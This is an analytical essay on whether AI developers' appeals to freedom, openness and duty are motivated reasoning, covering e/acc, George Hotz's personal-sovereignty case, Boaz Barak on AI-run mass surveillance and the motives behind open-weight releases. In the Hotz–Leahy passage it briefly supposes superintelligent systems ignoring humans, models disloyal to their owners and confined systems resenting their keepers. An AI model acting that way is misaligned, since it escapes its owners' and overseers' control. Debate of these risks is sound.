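# Why AI developers justify their work by freedom, openness and duty, and whether this is motivated reasoning

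## What is claimed, and what would have to be shown

People who build general-purpose artificial intelligence often justify their work in essays and interviews by appealing to the freedom to build and own the technology, the benefits of sharing it openly, or a duty to build it before someone worse does. Critics answer that these beliefs are convenient for people who wanted to do the work anyway. The dispute matters because legislators and the public rely on developers for much of what they know about AI and have to decide how far to believe them.

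These three statements appeal to freedom, openness and duty, in that order. In NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Weidmann, an independent developer, objects that a "very small set of entities" decides what AI models may do, which creates "a stifling intellectual climate" that he does not want to work in. Mark Zuckerberg, who founded and runs Meta, wrote in 2024 that "open-source is necessary for a positive AI future" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Dario Amodei, who co-founded and runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "not building the technology deprives humanity of benefits" or else leaves AI to authoritarian powers.

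### Three groups of developers

An AI developer is anyone who founds, runs or does technical work at an organisation that builds general-purpose AI models, or who independently modifies and releases such models. The evidence about these people is very uneven.

Founders and executives publish a great deal, and little of it is disinterested. Griffin and Wagner, in *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*, describe a genre of execut' manifestos that serve to establish each company's place in the field. Employed researchers and engineers mostly keep their reasons to themselves. Some of the better evidence comes from the journalist Jasmine Sun, who had hour-long, off-the-record conversations with staff at the leading companies and described them to the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026. Researchers have less reason to please an employer when speaking off the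 record, but readers cannot check who said what.

Independent developers like Weidmann usually start from models that a company has already released. They seldom work on frontier systems, which are models at or near the highest general capability of their time, but NPR cites an estimate from the International AI Safety Report that the gap is less than one year. An explanation based on salaries and shares may fit a founder but not apply at all to someone who gives software away.

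### Freedom, openness and duty

The freedom argument is that people should be allowed to build and own powerful AI without asking permission, and that restriction is the greater danger. It often comes with an ideal of personal sovereignty, in which individuals control the technology they depend on, free of states and companies. "Sovereign AI" can also mean other things. *Sovereign AI*, a post on the Mozilla.ai blog, distinguishes control by a nation, a company, a community and an individual. A country could run all its own models and still give its citizens no control over any of them.

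The openness argument is that powerful AI is safer or fairer when its parts are shared widely. According to CBS News, in *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence*, Zuckerberg concedes that releasing models carries risks but thinks it would be worse for laboratories to keep them to themselves. A model's weights are the internal values it acquires in training, which help determine its responses. If a company releases the weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone can run and alter it. Open-source AI, in the strict sense, also requires the code and information about the training data. The press and the companies blur the two terms. When Meta announced its Muse Glimmer model in August 2026, Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, called it open-source, while Griffin and Wagner called it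 open-weight and noted that users do not get everything that went into it. If the case for openness is that outsiders can inspect how a model was made, companies have to release more than the weights.

The duty argument is that one is permitted or obliged to build AI because others will anyway, because others would do it worse, or because people are owed its benefits. Permission is quite different from obligation. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, claimed at most permission when he said in June 2025 that AI was "happening whether I do it or not" and that he would rather take part than watch. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reprint the remark in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Amodei also treats powerful AI as inevitable in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), but he asks more of the builder. In *We Must Pace the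 Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices made by AI's builders and the societies that govern it, so how to build it matters as well as whether to.

Developers who make one of these arguments may reject another. In August 2026 Zuckerberg wrote in *The Future is for Everyone* that he could not understand why anyone who expects AI to eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance would rush to build it. He was arguing for openness and liberty, and against the outlook that underlies many of his competitors' sense of duty. His view also suits a company that is behind, as Amodei's suits one that is ahead, and this sort of fit makes critics suspicious.

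### Where the accusation comes from

The American novelist Upton Sinclair gave the familiar short version in 1935, when he remarked that a man will struggle to understand something "when his salary depends upon his not understanding it". Improbable Research's *Not Understanding* (2011) pairs this with a variant by Michael Bérubé that replaces salary with "tribal identity". Unlike Sinclair's version, Bérubé's could apply to an unpaid independent developer.

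Sinclair's remark has become a stock hypothesis on LessWrong, a forum where people have discussed AI risk for many years. The forum's wiki entry, *Sinclair's Razor*, applies it to an expert who rejects a proposition despite good evidence. The expert may be lying, or may have sincerely come to disbelieve the proposition so as to keep a comfortable position, which is a very different accusation. The entry also assumes that the evidence ought to convince anyone who has thought about it enough. So the razor may help explain an error once someone has established it on other grounds, but it cannot establish that the expert is wrong.

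In the AI debate, some critics at first aimed a related charge at the people giving warnings. The author Émile Torres told AFP in August 2023 (in a story carried by Space War) that longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to future generations, was a dangerous ideology. An essay on the blog Schneier on Security likewise blamed "doomsaying" on a technology elite, some of whom took their ideas from longtermism and the effective altruism movement. These critics focused on ideology more than pay. But Sinclair's version of the charge also fits people who give warnings, since a researcher whose employer raises money to prevent an AI catastrophe would also lose by concluding there is nothing to prevent.

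Yudkowsky and Soares make what is probably the fullest recent version of the charge against the builders. They think the purely cynical account, in which engineers take the money because someone else would build the thing anyway, is partly true but overstated. They also point to optimism, a culture that has grown used to extreme risk, and beliefs that people profess without quite feeling, and they suggest that those who really understood the danger did not found AI companies. Newer versions tend to be simpler. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto writes that readers of Amodei's September essay ranged from those who saw a marketing ploy ahead of a share offering to those who thought he did not go nearly far enough.

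### Four claims

Someone who says that AI developers believe what suits them is usually making four claims: that these beliefs are common among AI developers, that they are more common among developers than among comparable people, that the work or the wish to do it causes them, and that the beliefs are therefore less trustworthy. Evidence for one claim may not support the others.

A survey of a fair sample of staff, with separate questions on freedom, openness and duty, would support the claim that these beliefs are common if large shares agreed. So would a systematic reading of founders' statements, provided they weren't chosen for their content. It would count against the claim if most developers rejected the arguments or gave quite different reasons, such as curiosity or pay. The staff Sun interviewed included libertarians, leftists and people who do not care about politics. Qureshi summarises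 their motives as a mix of optimism for humanity, a belief that the technology is coming regardless, and a desire to secure their own future against a "permanent underclass". The belief that AI is coming regardless is part of the duty argument, while the wish to escape an underclass is openly admitted self-interest, which needs no rationalising. Sun spoke to friends, acquaintances and strangers, so her interviews are evidence that views vary but can't show how common each one is.

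Showing that the beliefs are *more* common among AI developers requires a comparison group, and the right group depends on the argument. For openness, it might be programmers of similar age and training who have never worked on AI. Enthusiasm for decentralised computing is much older than present AI. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) traces it to the hardware hackers whose movement led to the Apple II, and also expresses concern that the United States is falling behind on open weights. If ordinary programmers favour openness just as strongly, work on AI cannot explain the preference. For duty, the useful comparison is with people who accept the same estimate of the danger but have chosen not to build AI. The claim would be supported if a large gap remained after such matching, and weakened if the gap disappeared.

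Causation is harder to show, because nobody can assign people at random to found AI companies. The next best evidence is the order of events. It would be evidence for the claim if people's beliefs changed in a direction that benefits them after they took a job or adopted a new business model, and evidence against it if the beliefs came years before the job and outlasted it. Amodei's account shows how ambiguous a single history can be. He says in Part 2 of his essay that he joined the field in 2014 to speed up biomedical research, soon saw that AI would bring serious risks, and only then faced the "haunting question" of whether to work in it at all. His justification came after his career had begun, which is what one would expect if he talked himself into staying, and equally if he learned about the problem by working on it.

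Evidence of acts against interest would help, meaning choices in which a person gives up money, status or position and which the supposed bias would not predict. A staff member who resigns from an AI company over safety, as Alberto implies Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic, seems to be acting against interest. A founder's call for restraint is harder to judge, since it may reduce revenue but also win goodwill from regulators and recruits.

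The claim about trust does not follow from the claim about causes, because a job can change someone's mind by teaching them something. To justify distrust, one would have to show that developers would have come to believe the argument whether or not it was true, and that the rest of us are relying on their judgement instead of on premises we can check. Agreement from informed people with nothing to gain would count against distrust. Matt Lane came close to providing such agreement when he responded to Zuckerberg's essay, though his digital rights group, Fight for the Future, has commitments of its own that differ from Meta's. He called Zuckerberg "annoyingly out of touch on his best day" and said that only Meta would gain if everyone used Meta's systems, but he also told Chan and Ortutay that Zuckerberg is right about the importance of open-source AI.

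### Rival explanations

Motivated reasoning is reaching a conclusion because one wants it, by searching for and weighing evidence unevenly, usually without noticing. At least four other things could leave a profession full of people whose beliefs suit their work:

- Selection: people who already hold the belief join, found companies or stay, and nobody changes their mind.
- Shared culture: people absorb the belief from those they live and work among, whether or not it profits them.
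- Strategic speech: people state the belief for its effect on regulators, investors, recruits or customers, whether or not they hold it.
- The belief is well founded: developers hold it because the arguments for it are good.

These processes can operate together, even in one person, but they leave different evidence. To test for selection, one should look at who leaves. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) did much of his work on AI between 2011 and 2015 and then began to doubt the wisdom of it. If doubters tend to leave, those who remain will look increasingly unanimous without any of them having reasoned badly.

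Private documents are the best evidence of strategic speech. In October 2022 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, emailed his board that he wanted to release a language model people could run on their own hardware. One reason he gave was that this "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and makes it harder for newcomers to raise money. The email came out in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*, and Willison (2026) reproduced the passage. In another email on Willison's blog, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever called sharing everything the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes". These emails are much better evidence than the tone of a public essay or the fact, headlined by PPC Land, that Zuckerberg's letter never mentions advertising. But they show only that Altman and Sutskever knew openness had commercial uses. Both may also have believed in its public benefits.

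### What a quotation can settle

Much of the popular case against AI developers rests on striking remarks by famous founders. Before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world but that "in the meantime, there will be great companies". Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a sign that he did not really believe what he was saying. The remark might also have been gallows humour, or a sincere forecast from someone who saw no way to prevent the outcome.

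Even if we could establish which, we would not know how many developers agree with Altman, especially among staff and independents, and people repeat his remark because it is unusual. It includes no comparison with anyone outside the industry. It also does not reveal what he believed before he wanted to start a company, so it cannot show what caused the belief. Whether AI is likely to end the world does not depend on his state of mind when he said so. Quotations also go out of date, and a critic and an admirer of Zuckerberg could each find one that suits them. After his 2024 sentence about open source, Meta gave priority to models it could keep proprietary, by Griffin and Wagner's account, and then made its open-weight release of August 2026.

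## The argument from freedom

People who defend AI by appeal to freedom usually mean one of two things. Some want the freedom to build, because they think society learns by letting people try things. Others want personal sovereignty, because they distrust whoever would otherwise control the AI they rely on. Many people hold both views, but the two can go with very different estimates of the danger. Those who want the freedom to build tend to think fears about AI are exaggerated, while George Hotz, probably the best-known defender of personal sovereignty, expects AI to destroy society as we know it.

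### Freedom to build

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants technology, and AI above all, to advance as fast as possible. A Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Its main early text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, appeared on his Substack that July, and Studio Dirt relates how Forbes later revealed who he was: Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the chip company Extropic. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought similar ideas to a much larger audience in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which names Beff Jezos among its "patron saints". Put together, their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

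1. Progress comes from trying many different things and keeping what works.
2. No authority knows enough to pick the winners in advance.
3. Restriction means that people try fewer things, and others die waiting for technology that would have saved them.
4. So people should be free to build AI without permission, and markets should sort the good uses from the bad.

The *Notes* support the value of variety by appealing to Fisher's theorem of natural selection, under which a population's average fitness rises faster the more fitness varies within it. Suppose half of a population leave one offspring each and the other half leave three, for an average of two. In the next generation, the more fertile type makes up three quarters of the population and the average rises to 2.5. If everyone had left two, the average would have stayed at two.

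Markets work a bit like this when a failure harms only those who took part. If a start-up goes bankrupt, its investors lose their money and its rivals learn something. But the theorem assumes that a population is left to select from, and some failures of a very powerful technology could hurt everyone at once. Fitness also measures only how well something spreads, so a video feed that people couldn't stop watching would be extremely fit even if it harmed them.

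The second premise is stronger. The *Notes* point out that regulators see only part of a society, that information decays on its way up a hierarchy, and that corruption at the top harms everything below. Even a state that watched everyone would have to reason with models simple enough for people to understand. Andreessen cites the economist Friedrich Hayek for a similar view. These are good reasons to oppose a central plan for AI, but they also count against confident predictions that unrestricted AI will go well. An accelerationist can reply that nobody needs to predict anything, because markets correct mistakes as they appear. This reply depends on whether people could correct the worst mistakes. One defender of the movement, in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, likewise says the main disagreement is over whether markets have an "inherently aligning" effect. The *Notes* offer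 little evidence that markets have this effect, and describe e/acc as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process".

The third premise comes mostly from Andreessen. He writes that slowing AI at all will cause deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". The founders of e/acc debated AI safety on the podcast Moment of Zen, where topics included the "unpriced opportunity cost of upside" in pessimism about AI and whether society would mishandle AI as it had nuclear power.

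They are right that caution has a downside, and we can roughly estimate its size. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, so that a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill more than 8 billion. On these figures, a year's delay saves lives if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only some of the deaths, the threshold is lower. This ignores future generations and everything else that people care about, but it suggests that saving lives is a reason for speed only if the risk is tiny or delay would do little to reduce it. Andreessen does think the risk is tiny. In another essay of 2023, he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error. His argument depends much more on this belief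 about AI than on any belief about freedom.

The *Notes* also argue from physics that matter tends to arrange itself to capture and use more energy, that life and intelligence result from this tendency, and that we should therefore follow the "will of the universe". A contributor to a forum thread, *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, objects that something isn't good just because the universe does it, and reports that supporters reply that there is no point in fighting the universe. This is a poor reply, since if the outcome were certain, nobody would need a movement to speed it up. But the case for freedom to build doesn't really need the physics, since someone could accept the points about variety and knowledge without it.

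The physics does affect what the movement wants freedom *for*. The *Notes* say it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", from which some critics conclude that e/acc would accept human extinction. The defender in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* calls this a smear, because Verdon thinks a world with less consciousness would be worse. That only partly answers the worry, because machines might be conscious too.

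One supporter writes in *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* that the technology world needs a strong dose of libertarianism. Andreessen has supported both major parties' candidates, endorsing Hillary Clinton in 2016 and Donald Trump in 2024. In 2025 his firm, a16z, helped fund a political committee that backs candidates opposed to strict AI regulation. In July 2026 technology leaders published a letter supporting open-weight models. Not Boring's *AI is Oil, Not God* counts a16z among the companies behind the letter that stood to gain, since it invests in firms that use AI models or compete with them. The newsletter supports the letter but calls signing it "a selfish act" that also happens to help consumers.

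Verdon's company designs chips and Andreessen is an investor, so neither man is an AI developer in the strict sense. Their arguments are influential among developers, but their motives are weak evidence about the motives of people who build models.

### Personal sovereignty

Hotz, who became famous for hacking the iPhone, also works outside the leading AI companies. He founded tiny corp, which makes software meant to let anyone run neural networks on any device. In 2023 Lex Fridman asked him whether he agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI would almost surely kill everyone. Hotz answered "Yes, but maybe for a different reason", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for George Hotz*, though he soon added that he expected the species to survive but not society. He expected people to use AI against each other because it is much more usable than nuclear weapons. Those are poor tools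 of conquest, he said, because a conqueror wants a country to rule, not irradiated rubble.

He set out the rest of his argument that year in a debate with Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture. He argued that machine intelligence will keep growing unless some disaster stops it, so the only thing left to decide is who gets it. People exploit each other when they can, and if only a small group had superintelligent AI, they would rule everyone else the way a farmer rules his chickens, by being cleverer. But people with their own AI could use it to spot manipulation and resist. He concluded that even if AI is very dangerous, it is better for everyone to have it than for only a few trusted people to have it.

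Hotz extended the argument in a March 2026 essay, *Closed Source AI = Neofeudalism*. He argues that a monopoly on AI would grow stronger over time, unlike a monopoly on bombs, because AI can produce further inventions. He also objects that closed companies call AI a danger to the public while seeking the exclusive right to sell it. AI Productivity's *George Hotz Argues Closed-Source AI Creates a New Feudal Class System* explains that he thinks laboratories with so much computing power and talent will centralise power whoever runs them, and that he doesn't accuse Sam Altman or Dario Amodei of being bad people. His remedies include several competing families of models, affordable hardware, and a right for users to inspect and modify the systems they use.

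AI Productivity replies that medieval serfs could not change lords, whereas a customer can switch from ChatGPT to Claude in about thirty seconds. This is a fair criticism of the metaphor, but switching would not help much if all the companies forbade the same thing or a government put pressure on all of them. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, had already warned of "digital feudalism", meaning that users would be unable to "inspect, adapt, or control" the services they depend on. Being able to switch between two such services does not let users do any of those things.

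One need not share Hotz's politics to fear concentrated power. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) explores how human-level AI could radically concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions. He treats this as a tail risk and also thinks AI might bring unprecedented freedom.

It is less clear that giving everyone AI is the solution. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that nobody may be able to assemble a coalition strong enough to overthrow the government if many small institutions have open-source AI, *or* if several big companies are in a stalemate. If a stalemate is enough, there is an option between a monopoly and AI for everyone. Hotz rejects confining AI to approved companies. He thinks people mostly cooperate to exploit outsiders, so he could reply that a handful of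 companies can collude. Courts and elections are meant to prevent this, and how much of the argument people accept will probably depend on how much they trust those institutions.

Personal sovereignty may also be impossible. In *Individual Sovereignty* (2021), an essay on his blog, Hotz admitted that libertarian claims to it are almost always false once you look at where people's food and clothes come from. He asked how many people live off the grid with a washing machine and a computer, and called seasteading, or founding communities on the ocean, a "perpetual failure". His point applies to AI too, because someone who runs a model at home still needs chips that very few factories can make.

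The models may also be growing too large for individuals to run. Windows on Theory compares today's AI systems to the IBM mainframes of the 1960s, which were large, expensive and useful to the military. Computers became small enough for people to own in the 1970s, but AI has so far improved through ever larger data centres. Two people with the same model are not equals if one can run a million copies of it. Hotz partly anticipated this when he told Leahy that it would be a serious problem if one organisation acquired more than half of the world's computing power.

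### When wide possession protects

The claim that people are safer when everyone has AI depends on the balance of attack and defence, meaning how hard it is to do harm compared with preventing it. Hotz raised this in the debate, saying that encryption favours the defender, nuclear weapons favour the attacker, and it is unclear which side AI favours.

Encryption is an example of how the claim can be true, because giving everyone better computers does not hurt defenders if the encryption method is sound. A 128-bit key has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. An attacker who could test a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all, while the owner can encrypt a message in a fraction of a second. If everyone's computer became a thousand times faster, the attacker's search would take ten billion years. The owner could make the search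 as long as before by adding ten bits to the key, because each bit doubles the number of keys and 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024.

Personal AI might offer similar protection against spam or phone calls with a forged voice, because the model only has to examine what reaches its owner. Computer security in general is a harder case. Not Boring observes that the security company CrowdStrike benefits if defenders have the same intelligence as attackers. But even after a defender uses a model to find a flaw and releases a repair for everyone, an attacker needs only one machine whose owner has not installed it.

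The claim fails for contagious pathogens. Suppose a model could guide someone with ordinary training through making one, and that each year one in a million people who have the model would try. If *N* people have it and each tries with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of them tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. For a hundred people this is about 0.01%. For ten million it is over 99.99%, and we should expect around ten attempts. These numbers are invented, and many attempts would fail. But each new holder adds to the danger, and the millions of peaceful holders can't do much to cancel it. Their models might help to design a vaccine, but someone still has to test it, manufacture it and get it to people while the disease spreads. Even the Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed very fast, took most of a year to reach their first authorisations.

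In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that no law can both let anyone release any open model they like and deal with catastrophic risks. Supporters of freedom may answer that governments should control dangerous materials instead of software, for example by making companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders. This answer works for weapons that need unusual materials, but not for those that need only a computer. People who give it also accept that an authority sometimes knows enough to choose a sensible restriction, which many accelerationists deny.

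Hotz gave a more radical answer when he told Leahy that only an unbelievable degree of tyranny could stop people from building dangerous AI, and that he would rather die. Leahy disputed the first claim, arguing that people already cooperate to an astounding degree without tyranny. Hotz is entitled to prefer death to tyranny for himself, but a pathogen would also kill people who would have preferred the restriction. It is hard to see how respect for individual freedom could justify exposing them to it.

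The argument also assumes that a personal AI would be loyal to its owner. Leahy thinks superintelligent systems would deal with each other and ignore humans, unless someone does hard technical work that nobody has done yet. Hotz replied that he would treat his AI as an equal and hope for the best, and that confined systems would come to resent their keepers. He may be right that an owner can shape a model at home more easily than one that a company controls. But if the model might not be loyal to anyone, owning it offers no protection, and Hotz needs the technical problem solved at least as much as the companies do.

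### An older diagnosis

Arguments of this kind are older than modern AI. In "The Californian Ideology" (1995), Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, two media theorists in London, argued that Silicon Valley had combined the hippies' dislike of authority with a faith in free markets. People could hold both views because they believed new technology would soon make everyone free, so nobody had to choose between the left and the right. Barbrook and Cameron thought this belief hid how much Silicon Valley depended on others. Public money, much of it military, had paid for the early development of computers and the internet, and the freedom of well-paid technical workers depended on the labour of people who did not share it. They compared the technical workers to Thomas Jefferson, who wrote about liberty while owning slaves.

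Louis Rossetto, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, replied that the authors were ignorant of economics, and blamed Europe's weakness in technology on the kind of state direction they favoured. Gary Kamiya, writing in Salon, accepted much of their diagnosis but thought it ludicrous to link technological libertarianism with racism.

The history of public funding seriously weakens the claim that unrestricted private experimentation produced the computer age. But it doesn't show that governments could have foreseen what people would do with computers, which is the question Hayek's followers care about most. The diagnosis also doesn't establish whether AI is dangerous. It is mainly useful here as a warning to check whether people who claim independence actually have it, and Hotz's 2021 essay suggests that he would agree.

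Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* describes both effective altruism and e/acc as "a thin philosophical veneer" over the industry's old impulses. Scott (2026) argues in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that two seemingly opposed letters from the AI industry point toward the same future. If a few companies own the data centres, people may be free to download a model but have little power over how AI develops. A supporter of sovereignty could reasonably reply that a model people can download is still better than one a company can withdraw.

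### Freedom as a reason for limits

Some people at AI companies also use freedom to argue for restrictions. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* after his company signed an agreement with the US Department of War. Speaking for himself, he argued that authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of obedient people. In East Germany, he writes, one percent of the population served as informants, in addition to the secret police's full-time staff. AI could do this work without leaking anything or refusing an illegal order. He imagines a tax agency staffed by AI whose leaders order investigations of their political enemies. Each system might follow its own standards and still help them, because it would see one file at a time and could not tell why its superiors had chosen that person.

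Like libertarians, Barak is willing to accept some danger for the sake of liberty, and he says that Americans don't need to give up their freedom and privacy to be safe. But he concludes that companies should forbid the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and test for this risk as they do for biological weapons. He welcomed the agreement because he understood it to include such a ban.

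Commenters on the post doubted that the ban would work. One argued that OpenAI might be unable to enforce it in court, and another that surveillance could look like ordinary data analysis, especially in classified work that the company can't observe. Barak answered that mass surveillance is harder to hide than a single misuse, that a court case would at least expose it, and that OpenAI would not be working with the department's intelligence agencies for now. He admitted that it was too soon to declare victory. A third commenter thought that staff who align AI with its owners should quit, because large differences in power corrupt whoever benefits from them. This premise is very close to Hotz's, but the commenter concluded from it that people should stop building. A fourth was encouraged that almost 1,000 employees of Google and almost 100 of OpenAI had signed a petition called Not Divided.

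An accelerationist could accept much of this, since letting citizens build what they like is consistent with limiting what the state may do to them. Personal sovereignty is harder to reconcile with Barak's position. His safeguards work only if a company keeps control of the model, which is the kind of custody that Hotz calls feudal. If the company released a model good enough for the task, a government agency could run it on its own computers, and no contract or safety team could stop it. Barak also cites research by Lermen and colleagues in which language models identified, on a large scale, who had written anonymous text. People who have already published such text can't take it back, and having their own AI would not make them anonymous again.

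## The argument from openness

Many developers who defend releasing AI models don't share Hotz's fear of being ruled. They usually cite free software as proof that sharing a technology makes it safer and more useful. The strength of this argument depends on how closely a trained model resembles a computer program.

### From free software to open weights

The comparison goes back to Richard Stallman, who started the free software movement at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1980s. Siegel (2026), who worked in the office next door, describes their debate in *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years*. Stallman thought that software contains knowledge, so a company that hides its source code, the text that programmers write, is hiding knowledge. Siegel, who later co-founded the investment firm Two Sigma, at first insisted that software would advance only if companies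 kept control of it, but he gave in after about two years.

Stallman's free software movement demands four freedoms for anyone who uses a program: to run it for any purpose, to study it, to change it, and to pass it on. He defends them on ethical grounds, so he thinks a proprietary program is unjust to its users even if it works better than the free one. In 1998 a group of programmers who wanted to win over businesses began to say "open source" instead of "free software", and stressed that shared code was cheaper and more reliable. Stallman complained that they had dropped the ethical argument.

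AI companies, too, mostly argue that openness lowers costs and improves reliability. Their case is easier to test than Stallman's because it fails if openness doesn't bring these benefits. The best-known claim of this kind is Linus's Law, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Osborne (2024) traces it to the programmer Eric Raymond in *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*. Siegel thinks openness decisively won the argument about security, because a worldwide community found and fixed problems while secrecy relied on nobody looking hard for them.

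Weights are harder to inspect than code. A programmer can read source code line by line and often see what a faulty line does, but a model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can yet tell from them everything the model will do. Siegel calls them "magic numbers you can run but cannot explain". He distinguishes the code that runs a model from the code that built it, and complains that even companies famous for openness withhold the code that built their models and the training data. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) explains that the strict definition of open-source AI, which requires more than the weights, comes from the Open Source Initiative.

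Training also costs far more than volunteers can give. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that the labour behind open-source software was expensive but belonged to the engineers who contributed it. A model also needs hardware and energy, which somebody has to pay for. Even the BigScience Workshop, in which more than 1,000 people from 66 countries built the language model BLOOM, relied on a supercomputer that the French government subsidised. So an open model usually depends on a sponsor, which can withdraw its support.

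Developers also cannot recall a model they have released openly. They could not recall copies of a published program either, but if they found a flaw, they could publish a repair, and most users would want to install it. But if a model's flaw is that it helps people make weapons, the users who matter most would refuse the repair.

### Five arguments for release

The argument from inspection is the closest to Linus's Law. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July letter that a16z supported, argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, whereas a broad community can probe open models and develop safeguards for them. Researchers with the weights can indeed test a model without permission and study its internal workings. But a large community helps only if its members inspect the models, and Linåker and colleagues cite earlier findings that 1%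 of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, account for 99% of downloads. People also move on quickly from one new model to the next, and they often ask for documentation or support instead of contributing improvements. Anyone who finds a fault can correct their own copy, but not other people's.

Scientists need models they can download because a company can alter or withdraw a closed model at any time, and then nobody can repeat an experiment on it. Siegel notes that the same question may get a different answer next year, and the person asking won't know whether the world changed or the vendor changed the model. Downloaded weights stay the same, so they are enough for repeating experiments, but studying how the training data shaped the model also requires the data. A company could instead give selected researchers private access, but it would then be deciding who can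 scrutinize its model.

Releasing weights also increases competition. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and its developer expects to answer 100 billion requests. To recover the money, the developer has to charge one cent per request on top of the running cost. A rival that downloads the weights pays only the running cost, so prices fall and customers can change supplier. But the developer can then no longer charge the extra cent that would have paid for training. Releasing weights therefore makes most sense for a company that earns money from something else or has a patron.

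This problem gets worse if open models depend on distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. In that case, Artzi writes, they are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp", though he adds that people dispute how much distillation has gone on. If open models drove the closed companies out of business, their developers would lose the models they had been copying.

Low prices do not guarantee that power is widely dispersed, because a few companies could still decide what everyone's AI will refuse to do. Siegel compares this to a few firms buying every library and choosing which books people may read. Companies often say that they "democratise" AI, and Osborne separates four things they might mean: more people can use it, more people can build it, more people share the profits, or more people have a say in how it develops. Releasing weights makes AI much easier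 for more people to use and somewhat easier for them to build, but does not by itself give them a share of the profits or a say in decisions. Licences can also limit how far power spreads. When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, any company with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask for permission to use it. These limits are reasons to share more than the weights, and they hardly justify sharing less.

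Finally, countries want independence from foreign suppliers. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* praises open weights for ending a dependency that lets one government switch off another nation's AI overnight. Open weights also let people adapt models to languages that American companies neglect, as AI Singapore has done for South-East Asia and the volunteer network Masakhane for Africa. China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for open source to be encouraged in a July 2026 speech, but Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that he also asked for security and control in that speech. Fortune (2026) observed that Xi's support for open source put him on the same side as Jensen Huang, head of the American chip company Nvidia, who was promoting openness as a way for America to lead.

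Nobody can take back open weights once they have been downloaded. This is why a country can rely on them for its independence, but it also worries critics, because a terrorist can keep a copy too.

### What developers say about their motives

Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. Starting from a list of 250 heavily downloaded models, they sought a varied sample that included volunteer groups, research institutes, start-ups and large companies. The study can show the range of motives but not how common each one is. Some developers wanted to make AI available to more people or to support neglected languages. Others wanted to share costs, draw people into an ecosystem around their products, or promote open science and common tools. One of the researchers works at Hugging Face.

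Safety was largely absent from the findings, which the authors call striking. Their questions were about collaboration, motives and governance, so this doesn't show that developers are indifferent to safety. But if developers released models mainly because they thought it would make AI safer, they would probably have mentioned safety when explaining their reasons. The safety argument may matter more in letters to governments than in decisions to release models.

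Companies' motives are clearer from Osborne's own study of 43 AI software projects that companies donated to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source software. He read the companies' pitches and announcements, interviewed people involved, and ran a survey covering 16 of the projects. Every respondent said that attracting outside contributors was important, 88% said wider adoption was, and 63% said influencing industry standards was. One developer expected to benefit from "a community helping us achieve our own goals". Individual employees often had different reasons, such as giving something back or building a reputation. Developers had pushed for the donation in 38% of cases, and managers had decided on it in 44%.

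Osborne concludes that the donations were not primarily altruistic. This is more credible because he was a research contractor for the Linux Foundation and might have preferred a more favorable conclusion. But the sample was only 16 projects, so one different response would change a percentage by about six points. The companies were also giving up control of tools that were already public, which is a much smaller sacrifice and less dangerous than releasing the weights of a frontier system.

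Executives have been just as frank about why they release models openly. When Meta released Llama 2, Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, wrote that "openness isn't altruism" and that it benefits Meta as it does many others. Clegg acknowledged Meta's self-interest, but he might still have been too quick to believe that what is good for Meta is also good for others.

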